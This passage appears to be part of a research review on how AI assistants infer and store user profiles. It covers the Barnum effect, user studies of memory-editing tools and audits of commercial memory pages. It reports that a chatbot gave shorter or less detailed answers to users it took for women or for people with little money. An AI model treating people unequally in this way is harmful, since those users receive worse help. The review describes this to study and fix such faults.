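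Even regulators lack good data on how people use these controls. In August 2025 the European Commission sought outside researchers to help it find out, among other things, how often people adjust their recommendations or switch to a feed without profiling. Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use the control the law now entitles them to.

### Why assistants might be different, and why they might not

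A social platform earns money from attention, so a control that works can reduce its income. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as half when people switch to a chronological feed. Constantin (2026) replies in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* that Australian lawmakers regard heavy engagement as the harm, so they would count that fall as a success. But Mosseri also said that satisfaction scores dropped sharply, because brands and publishers who post a lot crowd out everyone else. If he is right, some people who turn off profiling are less satisfied with the feed they chose.

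People have more reason to correct an assistant's profile of them than an advertising profile. Correcting an advertising profile gets them better-targeted ads, which few people want enough to spend much time on. If Carol tells an assistant she isn't vegetarian, she gets better dinner suggestions. An assistant's summary is also far shorter than 524 keywords and much easier to understand. A company that sells subscriptions loses customers when its assistant gives bad answers, whereas a wrong interest on Facebook mostly wastes advertisers' money.

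Because of those differences, people will probably edit an assistant's profile more willingly than an advertising profile. The differences have less effect on whether people look at the profile, because the summary is still on a page that most users have no reason to open. Users who never found Facebook's list are just as busy when they use an assistant. An assistant that also draws on past chats can infer a deleted interest again, much as TikTok's feed went back to showing cooking videos.

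Platform companies and assistant makers may also have similar motives. Both want people to come back, which gives assistant makers some reason to offer controls that feel good whether or not they work.

The most important difference may be that an assistant often reveals which line of a profile produced its answer, while an ad seldom does. If an assistant answers Carol's question about dinner with "since you're vegetarian", she sees the error when it affects her, without visiting a settings page, and can reply immediately. Many more people might therefore try to correct an assistant's profile of them, even if visits to the settings page are as rare as they were on Facebook. But most would do so in the chat, and the memory systems in HEAMS seldom made the changes that users requested that way.

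## Whether people believe what a profile says about them

People can correct a profile only if they can tell a wrong description from a right one. Carol can tell at once that "is vegetarian" is wrong, but she would find "can be critical of herself" harder to judge. She would probably agree with it, as would almost anyone else. Researchers also depend on people's ability to recognize errors, because most studies measure a profile's accuracy by asking the person it describes.

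People are poor at judging whether vague or flattering descriptions of themselves are accurate, and some have believed a computer was reading their feelings when its output was random. They are much better at spotting specific mistakes about things they know first-hand.

### One horoscope for 39 students

In the classic experiment, reported in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer tricked his introductory class. The 39 students filled in a questionnaire on topics such as hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it, but all the sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the sketch's 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," from a newsstand astrology book.

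The students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Thirty-four gave it a 4 or a 5, and the average was 4.3. They then marked each statement true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 of the 13 on average. Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

Most of the students were probably right about the individual statements. Nearly everyone is self-critical at times, so the 38 who marked that line true had good reason to. But the students were wrong to think the questionnaire had revealed something about them in particular. As Forer points out, almost everyone has almost every trait to some degree, but people differ in how much of each trait they have, and the sketch left that out.

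A line like this does little harm in an assistant's profile, because it gives the assistant almost nothing to act on, but it inflates accuracy ratings. Forer's students accepted 79% of the statements from the astrology book, and the people Monteiro and colleagues studied rated 77% of the inferences from their ChatGPT histories as accurate. Those inferences came from each person's own conversations and may be far more informative than a horoscope, but researchers can't tell that from the percentage alone. They would also need to know how people rate a profile written for somebody else.

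Ratings of a whole profile are especially unreliable. Sixteen students gave the sketch a perfect 5, though only two had accepted all 13 statements. Students were more discerning when they judged each statement separately. Only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were "pretty unrealistic". Asking users about each line of a profile would therefore work better than showing them a whole summary and asking "Does this look right?"

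The effect has lasted. Replications in the 1970s and 1980s produced an average rating of 4.2, according to *The Barnum Effect*, a University of Western Ontario lecture. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 psychology students took a fake online test before their first course in psychological measurement. 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists.

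### When a computer writes the description

People may also hesitate to correct a profile because they trust the software's assessment over their own. Warshaw and colleagues (2015), in *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, gave people profiles of their personality and values that software had inferred from their social media posts. The 18 volunteers all came from one business in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*. They found the profiles "creepily accurate". They were allowed to edit them, but felt unqualified to change much because they trusted the "expert" algorithm. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, add that people hesitated even when they disagreed with the profile or thought it made them look bad. One participant said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am."

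These people noticed what they took to be an error and still left it in place. Clearer wording would not have helped them.

Trusting the software is sometimes reasonable. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) compared the two kinds of judgement in a sample of 86,220 volunteers, with the software using their Facebook likes. But the study measured accuracy mainly against the volunteers' own answers to a questionnaire. Predicting those answers better than someone's friends can doesn't show that a program judges people more accurately than they judge themselves.

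Springer and colleagues then tested an "E-meter" that supposedly measured how positive or negative a person's writing was, but actually moved at random. It changed with each longer word and drifted slowly up or down overall. Twelve people wrote about three recent events that had affected them emotionally, with the meter displayed beside their text. They gave its accuracy a median rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

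Some participants tested the meter by typing cheerful words and watching it move, and ended up trusting it. Others made excuses for its errors, including one who wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as though the meter might have detected how they really felt despite the words they used.

Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common this is, and four of them were acquaintances of the researchers and helped refine the meter. The drift would also have matched some people's writing by chance. But people made excuses for errors about their own moods, which is worrying because they should know their moods better than any program does.

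A larger experiment tested a kind of claim much closer to Carol's "experienced investor" line. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people completed sham astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game. They then read predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. The researchers had invented the predictions and randomly assigned each person good or bad ones.

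People in the study's reference group rated the validity of favourable AI predictions at about 5.1 on a seven-point scale, and unfavourable ones 1.2 points lower. Both kinds were equally baseless, so the difference can't reflect accuracy. Crediting a prediction to astrology instead of AI lowered its score by 0.7 points, so flattery mattered more than the supposed source. Lee and colleagues found no evidence that more analytical thinkers were harder to convince.

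This preference for good news fits the behaviour of Britland's students, none of whom removed the credit they hadn't earned. But Carol's line is easier to check than a prediction, because she can recall how many investments she has made.

People also believe what language models tell them about themselves. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) describes people on Chinese social media who ask chatbots to tell their fortunes. Many of those who take a clear position call the readings from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, highly accurate, and some call them "scarily" so. But people are more likely to post about a surprisingly accurate reading than an unremarkable wrong one, so their posts can't show how widespread the belief is.

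### When people change to fit the label

If people believe a wrong description, they may start to resemble it. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) reports four studies of ads targeted using people's online behaviour. When people realised that an ad reflected a guess about what kind of person they were, they adjusted their view of themselves to match, which affected their behaviour. In one experiment, an ad for a "green" product made people feel more environmentally conscious, but only if they knew the ad was targeted at them, according to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*.

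Labels given openly can work in the same way. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are, but can they change you too?* describes a classic study in which people called "charitable" after donating were more likely to donate again.

A profile can therefore become more accurate without changing. Suppose an assistant rates Carol's appetite for financial risk 8 out of 10, when she would have rated it 4. If reading this raises her own rating to 5, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3. If she then asks about riskier funds, the assistant will treat her questions as further evidence for its rating. A researcher who surveyed her at that point would conclude that the profile had improved. To avoid this, researchers should record people's views of themselves before showing them the profile.

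Summers and colleagues found that a label changed people's self-image only when it plausibly fitted something they had done. Absurd errors, such as Facebook listing an Argentine province among someone's interests, are therefore unlikely to have this effect. Plausible errors are more dangerous. For example, Carol once pasted in a question about options trading, which gives the label "experienced investor" just enough support to be believable.

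A profile page might affect people more than an ad does because it states the label outright, or less because, unlike an ad, it lets them edit or reject the label.

Many people would welcome some of these changes, such as becoming more charitable, even if a slightly generous label had encouraged them. But misplaced confidence can be harmful. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and people's sense of themselves, cites a study of chatbots that encouraged users to reflect on their health. Users felt more capable, but they also overestimated their ability to diagnose themselves and delayed seeking medical help. Those chatbots did much more than display a label, but Carol risks the same kind of harm if she comes to think she understands options.

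### Controls that do nothing

People can also misjudge whether their edits have worked. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) built an experimental social media feed with settings that either worked or changed the posts at random. Viewers were more satisfied when they had the settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't behave as they expected, they often blamed themselves. Someone whose profile correction has no effect might likewise assume that they worded it badly.

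A larger follow-up found that fake controls had much less effect on satisfaction. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 American adults each browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical-looking slider that showed random posts, and others had no slider. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. In the 2018 study, the fake slider had added about one point.

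Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original fake slider may have been useful by accident. Participants in the 2018 study saw only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider gave them something new to read, while participants in the later study could scroll for more posts.

The smaller figure is more believable, since it comes from a broad population sample and some of the same researchers worked on both studies. It also agrees with *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, which reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Having a choice rarely made participants feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it improved their chances.

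So a company probably can't make people much happier by adding an edit button that does nothing. But it still can't tell from user satisfaction whether the button works. Fewer than a third of the people given a slider used it, and those who used a slider that did nothing felt in control about as often as those who used a working one.

### When people reject a description

People don't always believe a computer's description of them. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) repeated the E-meter experiment with a meter that actually estimated emotion, with moderate errors. It had learned from thousands of short diary entries which words tended to go with good and bad moods. Forty-one people used it while writing about an emotional experience.

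Some participants saw only the meter's overall reading. The more it disagreed with their own view of their writing, the less accurate they rated it (a correlation of −0.90). That is how people should judge a claim about their own feelings, and it makes the results from the random meter less alarming.

The rest also saw each word highlighted by the mood the meter associated with it. In this group, the correlation almost disappeared. People who agreed with their reading lost confidence when they saw how the meter had produced it, for example by counting "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled". People who disagreed with their reading rated the meter more highly than similar people who saw no highlighting, apparently because they could see what it was meant to do.

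Showing the evidence for an inference could therefore make a wrong inference more believable. For example, "Is vegetarian, because she asked for vegetarian recipes twice" sounds reasonable. Carol probably wouldn't believe it, because she remembers her brother's visit, but she might accept equally weak evidence that she is impatient. The experiment included only 41 people, so it justifies no more than testing such explanations before relying on them.

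People also object when software misdescribes their feelings. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an AI system reworded people's accounts in the first person, sometimes making them more positive. One participant complained that it was "putting words in my mouth" and wanted control over how it described their feelings. In *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues had people try emotion-recognition software in daily life for about a week. The participants criticised it and described patterns in its mistakes, though the researchers had designed the exercise to encourage criticism.

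The most detailed evidence comes from *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026), which studied profiles that a language model wrote about 20 employees of one large organisation. The model read 90 days of each person's meeting transcripts and work chats, then rated their communication style on 92 statements, such as "I like to talk a lot", grouped into 23 traits. The participants rated themselves on the same statements before they saw the model's ratings, which came with its reasons and excerpts from their own conversations.

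The participants often disagreed with the model, and usually stood their ground:

| What participants decided | Reviews of a trait |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the model from the start | 141 |
| Kept their own rating and rejected the model's | 142 |
| Settled on something in between | 42 |
| Adopted the model's rating | 31 |
| Reached no clear decision | 55 |

When participants disagreed and reached a decision, they kept their own rating about two-thirds of the time. The counts are approximate because the researchers had to interpret what people said aloud. Still, the result is very different from what Forer found in his classroom. These participants had committed to a rating beforehand, and they judged one trait at a time with the evidence in front of them.

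It is less clear whether those who changed their minds were right to. Some remembered things they had overlooked, including a tense exchange that one participant had played down. But the model tended to overrate desirable traits. On preciseness, which covers being structured and concise, it scored people an average of 1.7 points higher on a five-point scale than they scored themselves. One person who reconsidered after seeing such ratings said, "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself". That person may have been right, or may have been swayed by flattering ratings that came with quotations.

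Agreement could be just as hard to interpret. When the model found no examples of a trait such as anger, the software automatically gave the lowest rating. One participant called such a rating "very reflective of me". The rating may have been correct, since many people never lose their temper in a work meeting, but it didn't show that the model could detect anger.

Self-ratings may not be the best guide to how an assistant should behave either. The participants also ranked draft replies to workplace messages without knowing how the model had produced them. Replies based on the model's profile came first 42.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% for replies that used no personal information and 25% for replies based on the participants' own ratings. The profile-based replies also drew on excerpts from people's real conversations, which may explain much of their advantage.

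### Which entries a person can check

People can reliably check an entry when it is specific enough to be wrong and they know something to compare it with. Carol can check entries about her job, her diet, her half-marathon, her wishes and anything she has told the assistant. She is usually a good judge of her present mood too, unless she defers to a machine that is supposed to measure it.

A user is less reliable when judging what a profile says about her traits and abilities, because she would need to know how she compares with other people. She can't check a prediction until the time it refers to. And if a line is true of nearly everyone, her agreement with it is very little evidence that the assistant understands her in particular.

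Shang and colleagues found that the model and the participants agreed most on directly observable behaviour, such as not taking anger out on others, and least on abstract tendencies, such as always having important conversations. This suggests that replacing judgements with the observations behind them would make profiles easier to correct. "Is an experienced investor" would become "asked one question about options trading". Carol could confirm that from her chat history and add that the question was for her brother-in-law.

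## User studies of assistants that show people what they have inferred

Most people are curious when they see what an AI system has inferred about them, and they rate most of it as accurate. They also want to correct it and limit who can use it. But few researchers have tested whether an assistant does better work after people review or edit what it has stored. In the largest such test, people building web applications with a coding agent got better results when the agent asked them to review its memory. People who were only given an editable memory file hardly ever changed it.

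### From chat history to inferences

Monteiro and colleagues, led from Carnegie Mellon University, built the Reflective Layer, a tool that shows people what a language model can infer from their ChatGPT history. The tool reads up to 100 of a person's recent conversations and takes at most four of the person's messages from each. A small language model turns the messages into factual notes, such as "works as a software engineer at Google", and links each note to its source message. The tool then finds related notes from other chats, and a stronger model draws conclusions from them, for example that the engineer probably earns between $180,000 and $250,000. The stronger model also scores its confidence in each conclusion and how sensitive the conclusion is. Users can trace any conclusion back through the notes to the messages behind it.

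The tool made an average of 411 inferences about each of the 18 participants from an average of 208 messages, or about two per message. Participants explored their inferences for about 15 minutes and picked one that stood out in each of six categories, such as relationships, interests and goals. The tool then added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category. This gave each person 12 inferences to rate, except for one who had 11, for a total of 215.

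Participants rated 77.2% of the 215 inferences accurate, and their comfort with the inferences averaged about 4 out of 5. Afterwards, they rated their interest at 4.3 out of 5 and their fear at 1.7. One participant compared the tool to a journal.

As with Forer's horoscope, a high accuracy rating proves little by itself, and the 215 inferences weren't a random sample. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) used a more demanding test. Twenty people chatted with a chatbot for one to seven weeks, and a language model then used the chats to answer a questionnaire about each person's values. Participants compared a chart of the model's answers with a chart of their own, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 preferred their own, though some may have remembered their answers. If the charts had been equally convincing, 15 or more people would have preferred their own only about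 2% of the time. Thirteen of the 20 still left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

The Reflective Layer adapts a method from *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025). That paper tested the method on email, and 18 people rated 76% of the inferences accurate. One person found interests in their profile that came from a phishing email. A link to the source makes such mistakes easy to catch. Monteiro's participants used the links to work out whether the tool had misread the context or made something up. But in the emotion-meter experiment, showing people the evidence made wrong readings more believable. A link probably helps most when people remember why they wrote the message, or know that they didn't write it.

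### Wrong, or right but unwelcome

Fourteen of the 18 people in the Carnegie Mellon study were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One of the two main reasons Monteiro and colleagues found was that people considered the inference inaccurate, which happened in 22 cases. One person had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another had made a single request, which the tool treated as a habit.

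In 15 other cases, the inference was accurate but the person didn't want it to come up. One concerned legal records and gender identity, which the participant called a sensitive topic in the current political climate. Another revealed unpublished research.

Participants also rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences as not worth the system having. One, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no reason for it to store anything about family.

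Discomfort is an unreliable guide to errors. Participants rated about 34 of the inferences inaccurate but were uncomfortable with only 22 of those. Someone who corrected only the entries that bothered them would leave about a third of the errors in place, which could easily include Carol's "experienced investor" line.

Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them. Average comfort was 1.74 out of 5 for inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising, and 3.17 for those that felt intrusive but not surprising, though only 12 inferences fell into the second group. Several participants were less troubled by what the system had inferred than by how it could have done so.

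Participants wanted to correct or remove inferences that were wrong. When an inference was right but unwelcome, some were happy for the system to keep it as long as they could restrict its use. On average, participants rated their comfort at 3.75 out of 5 if the AI company used an inference to improve future conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act for them.

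An edit button offers only the first remedy. If Carol could restrict the line about her antidepressant instead of deleting it, the assistant could still check for drug interactions without mentioning her medication in other conversations or telling advertisers about it. Some participants also wanted inferences to expire or wanted the system to ask before sharing them.

Participants also objected that the system treated everything they typed as a description of themselves. The chats included class assignments, pasted documents and messages from other people who shared the account. Carol's question about options trading for her brother-in-law is a similar case. An assistant could avoid many of these errors by asking "Is this about you?" before it stores an inference.

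All of this is evidence only about what people want, because participants couldn't correct an inference and then see whether ChatGPT's answers improved. The inferences also came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT may not make the same ones.

### A dashboard for the hidden user model

TalkTuner, a dashboard that Chen and colleagues built in 2024, shows people the chatbot's hidden model of them and lets them change it to get a new answer. It appears to be the first such system that researchers tested with users.

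Its probes work by simple arithmetic. At each layer of the Llama 2 model, the chatbot represents each word or part of a word as 5,120 numbers. To read the user's gender, the software adds an unfinished sentence to the conversation, "I think the gender of this user is", and records the numbers at the end of it. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It then converts the total, s, into a probability:

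p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. The researchers found the weights by training the probe on conversations in which a language model played a user of a known gender. They used the same method for age, education and socioeconomic status.

The weights also define a direction in the space of those 5,120 numbers. To make the chatbot treat the user as male, the software moves the numbers in the "male" direction:

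new activations = old activations + 8 × direction

It does this at ten layers and repeats it until the answer is complete. The prompt stays the same, but the chatbot continues as if it were talking to a man.

The probes that best read the chatbot's hidden model of the user weren't the best at changing it, so Chen's team trained a second set on the end of the user's last message, just before the chatbot answers. They tested both sets with 30 questions per attribute, including how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 correctly matched pairs of answers to the kinds of user they were written for 93 to 100% of the time with the second set and 80 to 93% with the first. The test shows that the controls change the answers, but not whether the changes improve them.

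The percentage on the dashboard and the button beside it can rely on different probes, so a designer who has found a good way to display a hidden user model still has to test separately whether people can change it.

Nineteen people tried TalkTuner in single sessions, asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, well below the 94 to 98% its probes scored on conversations written by language models. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, but with eight men and 11 women, the gap could look quite different in a larger study. The researchers didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check the dashboard's guesses about it.

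Seeing the chatbot's inference about a user could be useful even when it was wrong. One man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that it had inferred he was a woman. This explained the suggestions, so he knew what to correct. A text profile that omitted the inferred gender would not have helped him do this.

Participants rated their desire to use the controls at 6 out of 7, and five said they preferred the controls to explaining themselves in a long prompt. Five also found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them. One pointed out that a person with little money might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low".

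### What people found by switching attributes

Many participants used the controls to see how the chatbot would respond to somebody else. Nearly half of them found answers they considered biased. One asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day trip. Another got much shorter answers when she changed the education or status setting. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

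These discoveries lowered some people's trust in the chatbot. One woman, who got better answers when the chatbot took her for a man, said it felt as though "there was an extra filter" over the information she received. Ten participants had said they trusted the chatbot more when its picture of them was accurate, but this woman got worse answers when it correctly identified her as a woman. Her loss of trust was reasonable, so a satisfaction survey that counted it against the dashboard would be misleading.

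The switches may exaggerate how differently the chatbot treats men and women in ordinary use. Pinning a gender sets the dashboard to 100% and pushes the model's activations by a fixed amount, which may be further than a normal conversation would. Participants also compared only a few answers, so their reports are good reasons to run a proper test but don't show how large the difference is.

Two examples from these studies show that an edit can improve an answer for different reasons. One man was offered dresses. If he sets his gender to male, he corrects an error and should get more suitable clothing advice. One woman got a better answer after changing her gender from female to male, even though this made her profile wrong. The fault was in the chatbot, which gave her less information when it identified her as a woman.

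This suggests a rough test. If an answer improves when someone corrects their profile, the profile was probably the problem. But if making the profile less accurate improves the answer, the system is probably treating people differently in a way it shouldn't, as when someone has to enter the wrong gender to get a full answer about hiking. There are exceptions, such as an expert who enters "beginner" only to get plainer explanations.

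Letting users edit an assistant's model of them is a poor remedy for unequal treatment. It helps only those who discover that changing an attribute can get them better answers, and they have to misdescribe themselves to do it. A woman who sets her gender to male may also get worse advice when sex matters, for instance about the symptoms of a heart attack.

Editing does work well, though, for finding unequal treatment. Chen and colleagues hadn't expected the chatbot to shorten a holiday for someone with less money, and learned about it only because a participant tried changing the chatbot's estimate of their wealth. Developers could treat such discoveries as bug reports and fix the chatbot for everyone, but they would learn the wrong lesson if they counted them as successful personalisation.

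### What has followed TalkTuner

TalkTuner's figures come from Llama 2, a 2023 model, and shouldn't be applied to today's far more capable assistants, which may model their users more accurately or treat groups more evenly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses TalkTuner as its example of a dashboard for a chatbot's user model.

The closest successor is *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), which also changes a model's activations to personalise its answers. It compares several ways for users to control this, including one where the user calibrates the strength of a preference before the conversation and another where the software adjusts it according to the user's reactions. An exploratory user study found that steering brought answers closer to users' preferences. However, the conversations started with no information about the user, so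 people were stating their preferences rather than correcting what the chatbot had already inferred about them.

Other dashboards show the chatbot's own traits rather than what it has inferred about the user. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people designed chatbots, and some of them saw a display of the personality traits their design would produce. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) tracks how a chatbot's personality shifts during a conversation. Displays like these may help people predict what a chatbot will do.

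### What people want from an assistant's memory

Interviews suggest that many people don't know what an assistant's memory is or how to edit it. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. Some thought that memory lasted only for a single chat. Others thought the company added their conversations to the model's training data. One wasn't sure a memory function existed.

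These misunderstandings affect what people do. Someone who thinks the assistant forgets everything when a chat ends has no reason to look for a memory page, and may reveal more than they otherwise would. One participant had switched the memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

Participants complained that they couldn't see how the system created memories or choose what went into them. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, an analysis of 2,050 ChatGPT memories found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. Some of the people Zhang's team interviewed wanted to approve each memory. One thought the system summarised too much and that users should write the memories themselves, with "no need for the LLM to refine."

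Having users write the memories themselves would avoid some over-inferences. Carol, for example, would never have written "is vegetarian" on the basis of two recipes. But people would have to do the writing, and they would leave out whatever didn't occur to them. Zhang and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the assistant drafts each memory and holds it until the user approves, changes or rejects it.

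Participants also wanted to know which memories the assistant had used in an answer. One complained that ChatGPT showed when it updated a memory but not which memories it was using. Another had asked about combustion, and the subject later turned up in answers about an unrelated course. If the assistant had shown him the memory behind those answers, he could have removed it or limited it to one subject.

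Participants worried most about information they had never given the system. They wanted it to show them what it had inferred, how confident it was, and how to delete the inference. Some doubted that deletion would work, since an entry could disappear from the page but remain in the company's database. A better page can't settle that doubt, because they don't trust the page to show what the company has stored.

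Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds for *AI Never Forgets*. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them, and they strongly wanted to see and control more of it.

People don't all want the same controls. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built their own support chatbots, several participants wanted to remove past conversations, while others wanted the chatbot to keep everything. One suggested blocking certain memories and reactivating them later. That would suit someone who is grieving and doesn't want reminders for now but would hate to lose the record.

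These interviews are better at revealing problems than at showing how common they are. Zhang's participants were between 19 and 27, and nearly all had or were studying for a degree. Several had little or no experience of assistant memory, so they were partly describing a product they had imagined. ChatGPT has also changed. By September 2026, it showed a summary by default instead of a list of individual memories, according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026). A summary is quicker to read but can make it harder to tell which past remark a sentence came from.

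### When people edit a memory over several sessions

Most of the studies lasted a single session, with about 20 participants who were mostly young, well educated or used to AI. People can spot an error in one session, but it is too short to show whether they will keep checking or whether a correction will still hold a month later. Longer studies are feasible. *MemUse* (2026) collected satisfaction ratings from 40 people over four months, across 1,872 chat sessions and seven memory conditions. Researchers could use the same design and randomly choose which participants can edit what the assistant has inferred about them.

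In a study by Shaikh's team, five people ran an assistant called Gumbo on their computers for five days, while it built a user model from screenshots and suggested ways to help. They rated 79% of the inferences they checked as accurate and a quarter of the suggestions as strong or excellent. One participant said she would hide judgements of her abilities, even true ones, and see only the suggestions. The researchers recruited only acquaintances and friends of acquaintances, because participants had to trust them a great deal to install the software. The team did not measure whether correcting the user model improved the suggestions.

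The best evidence on results comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*. They studied a coding agent's memory, which holds rules and facts such as "prices are stored as integer cents". They randomly assigned 132 people to three groups, balanced for experience, and asked everyone to build two web applications with the agent over four sessions.

In one group, the agent managed its own memory, and people could read a summary of it and ask for changes in the chat, much as they can with consumer assistants. A second group could directly edit a plain text file containing the agent's memory. The third group used a system called MemoSync, which asks people to approve new memories, shows which ones the agent plans to use for each request, and afterwards reports whether the agent followed them.

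| Average per person | Automatic memory | Editable file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the finished applications | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| How well stored memories matched what the person wanted | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |
| How accurately the person judged what the agent had stored | 87.1% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| Times the person inspected the memory | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
| Times the person changed or approved something | under 1 | under 1 | 25.3 |

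The MemoSync group built better applications than the other two groups. They inspected and adjusted the memory far more often, but took no longer and reported no more effort.

The group with the editable file could change anything in it, but on average about one person in four made a single change in roughly two hours. This group also had the least accurate idea of what the agent had stored, probably because the file kept growing and they stopped reading it. Being able to edit the file had almost no effect until the software drew people's attention to particular entries.

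That group also scored higher than the one with automatic memory, even though its stored memories were further from what people wanted. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the file kept technical details that automatic memory compressed or dropped.

It is uncertain how much of MemoSync's advantage came from human review. The system also selected relevant memories for each request and checked the agent's work against them, which could have improved the code without human help. The advantage appeared in the first session, before the agent had much to remember. Many of the 25 actions were approvals the system had requested, not corrections people made on their own initiative. Researchers could separate these effects by giving another group the same memory selection and checking without human review.

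Before the experiment, the researchers ran the agent on the same tasks with no stored memory, and it earned about half of the points. The group with automatic memory and the group with the editable file also earned about half. Ordinary memory may therefore have added very little, although participants had to describe the tasks in their own words, which could have lowered their scores and hidden a benefit from memory.

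Zhang and colleagues then gave MemoSync to nine developers for a week of work on their own projects. One had previously kept a memory file of more than 2,000 lines and looked at it only when something went wrong. Another left the agent running while writing a paper, and came back to a warning that the agent had ignored a stored rule. Over the week, six of the nine let the agent work alone for longer stretches. This could reflect well-founded trust or fading attention, and the study didn't score the quality of their code that week.

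The developers also grew tired of approving memory entries. One thought the system should save a plainly stated naming preference without review, and others wanted to skip the review for simple instructions. They still wanted the system to ask when it needed their judgement. With Carol, the system would store "I teach chemistry" without asking, but check with her before concluding that she was vegetarian.

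## Audits of the profiles that assistants keep

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each have a page where people can read and correct what the assistant remembers about them. No page shows everything that can shape an answer, and deleting an entry usually doesn't delete the chat it came from. The entries seem fairly faithful. In an audit of 2,050 ChatGPT memories, about nine in ten followed from what the user had typed. The answers are less reliable. When researchers gave 12 models three facts about a person and asked for something personal, such as a dating profile, the facts didn't support about two-fifths of what the models wrote about that person.

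### What the memory pages show

ChatGPT's page is a written summary, which users can correct by typing into a box or highlighting a phrase to change. OpenAI also lets some users go back to the older list of separate saved memories, which some people miss. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on the company's forum, one person says they used the list as a "lightweight configuration layer", or a set of standing instructions. The objection to replacing the list is reasonable, because a saved memory stays until the user deletes it, while ChatGPT keeps revising what it draws from past chats. Someone who corrects the summary can't be sure their wording will still be there next month.

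Gemini's summary groups details under headings such as work and relationships, and keeps a history of changes. Users can edit the text directly or type an instruction. Google officially offers the page only to paying adults in the United States, but Keverenge opened it on a free account outside the country. Gemini also adds details from connected apps, so a line about Carol could come from an email someone else wrote.

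Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) describes Claude's memory as a list of short files, each on one topic. People edit a file by describing the change in a prompt bar, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. Claude could misread the request, but the person can open the file afterwards to check. People who allow Claude to remember sensitive subjects get a notice each time it saves something about one. Claude never saves certain facts, such as immigration status or criminal history, even when the user asks.

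| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the page shows | A summary | A summary under headings | A list of topics |
| How people correct it | Type a correction or highlight a phrase | Edit the text or type an instruction | Describe the change |
| What else can shape answers | Past chats, files, connected apps, custom instructions | Past chats, connected apps, saved instructions | Past chats, which Claude can search on paid plans |

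Anthropic tells users that they can see exactly what Claude remembers, but Claude can also search past chats for facts that it hasn't stored as memories. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes chat search as a separate feature with its own switch. The search appears as a step in the conversation, so an attentive user will at least notice it.

Gemini has a similar gap. It uses past chats to generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalised insights", and people who want it to stop using a particular chat have to delete that chat, because editing the summary isn't enough.

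### Whether a deleted entry can come back

A deleted entry can come back if the software reads its source again. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved fact from ChatGPT completely to delete the memory and the chat where they first shared it, then to check the summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. Suppose Carol mentioned her antidepressant in two chats, uploaded a prescription and has a pharmacy receipt in a connected email account. She would have to deal with all four sources as well as the entry in her profile.

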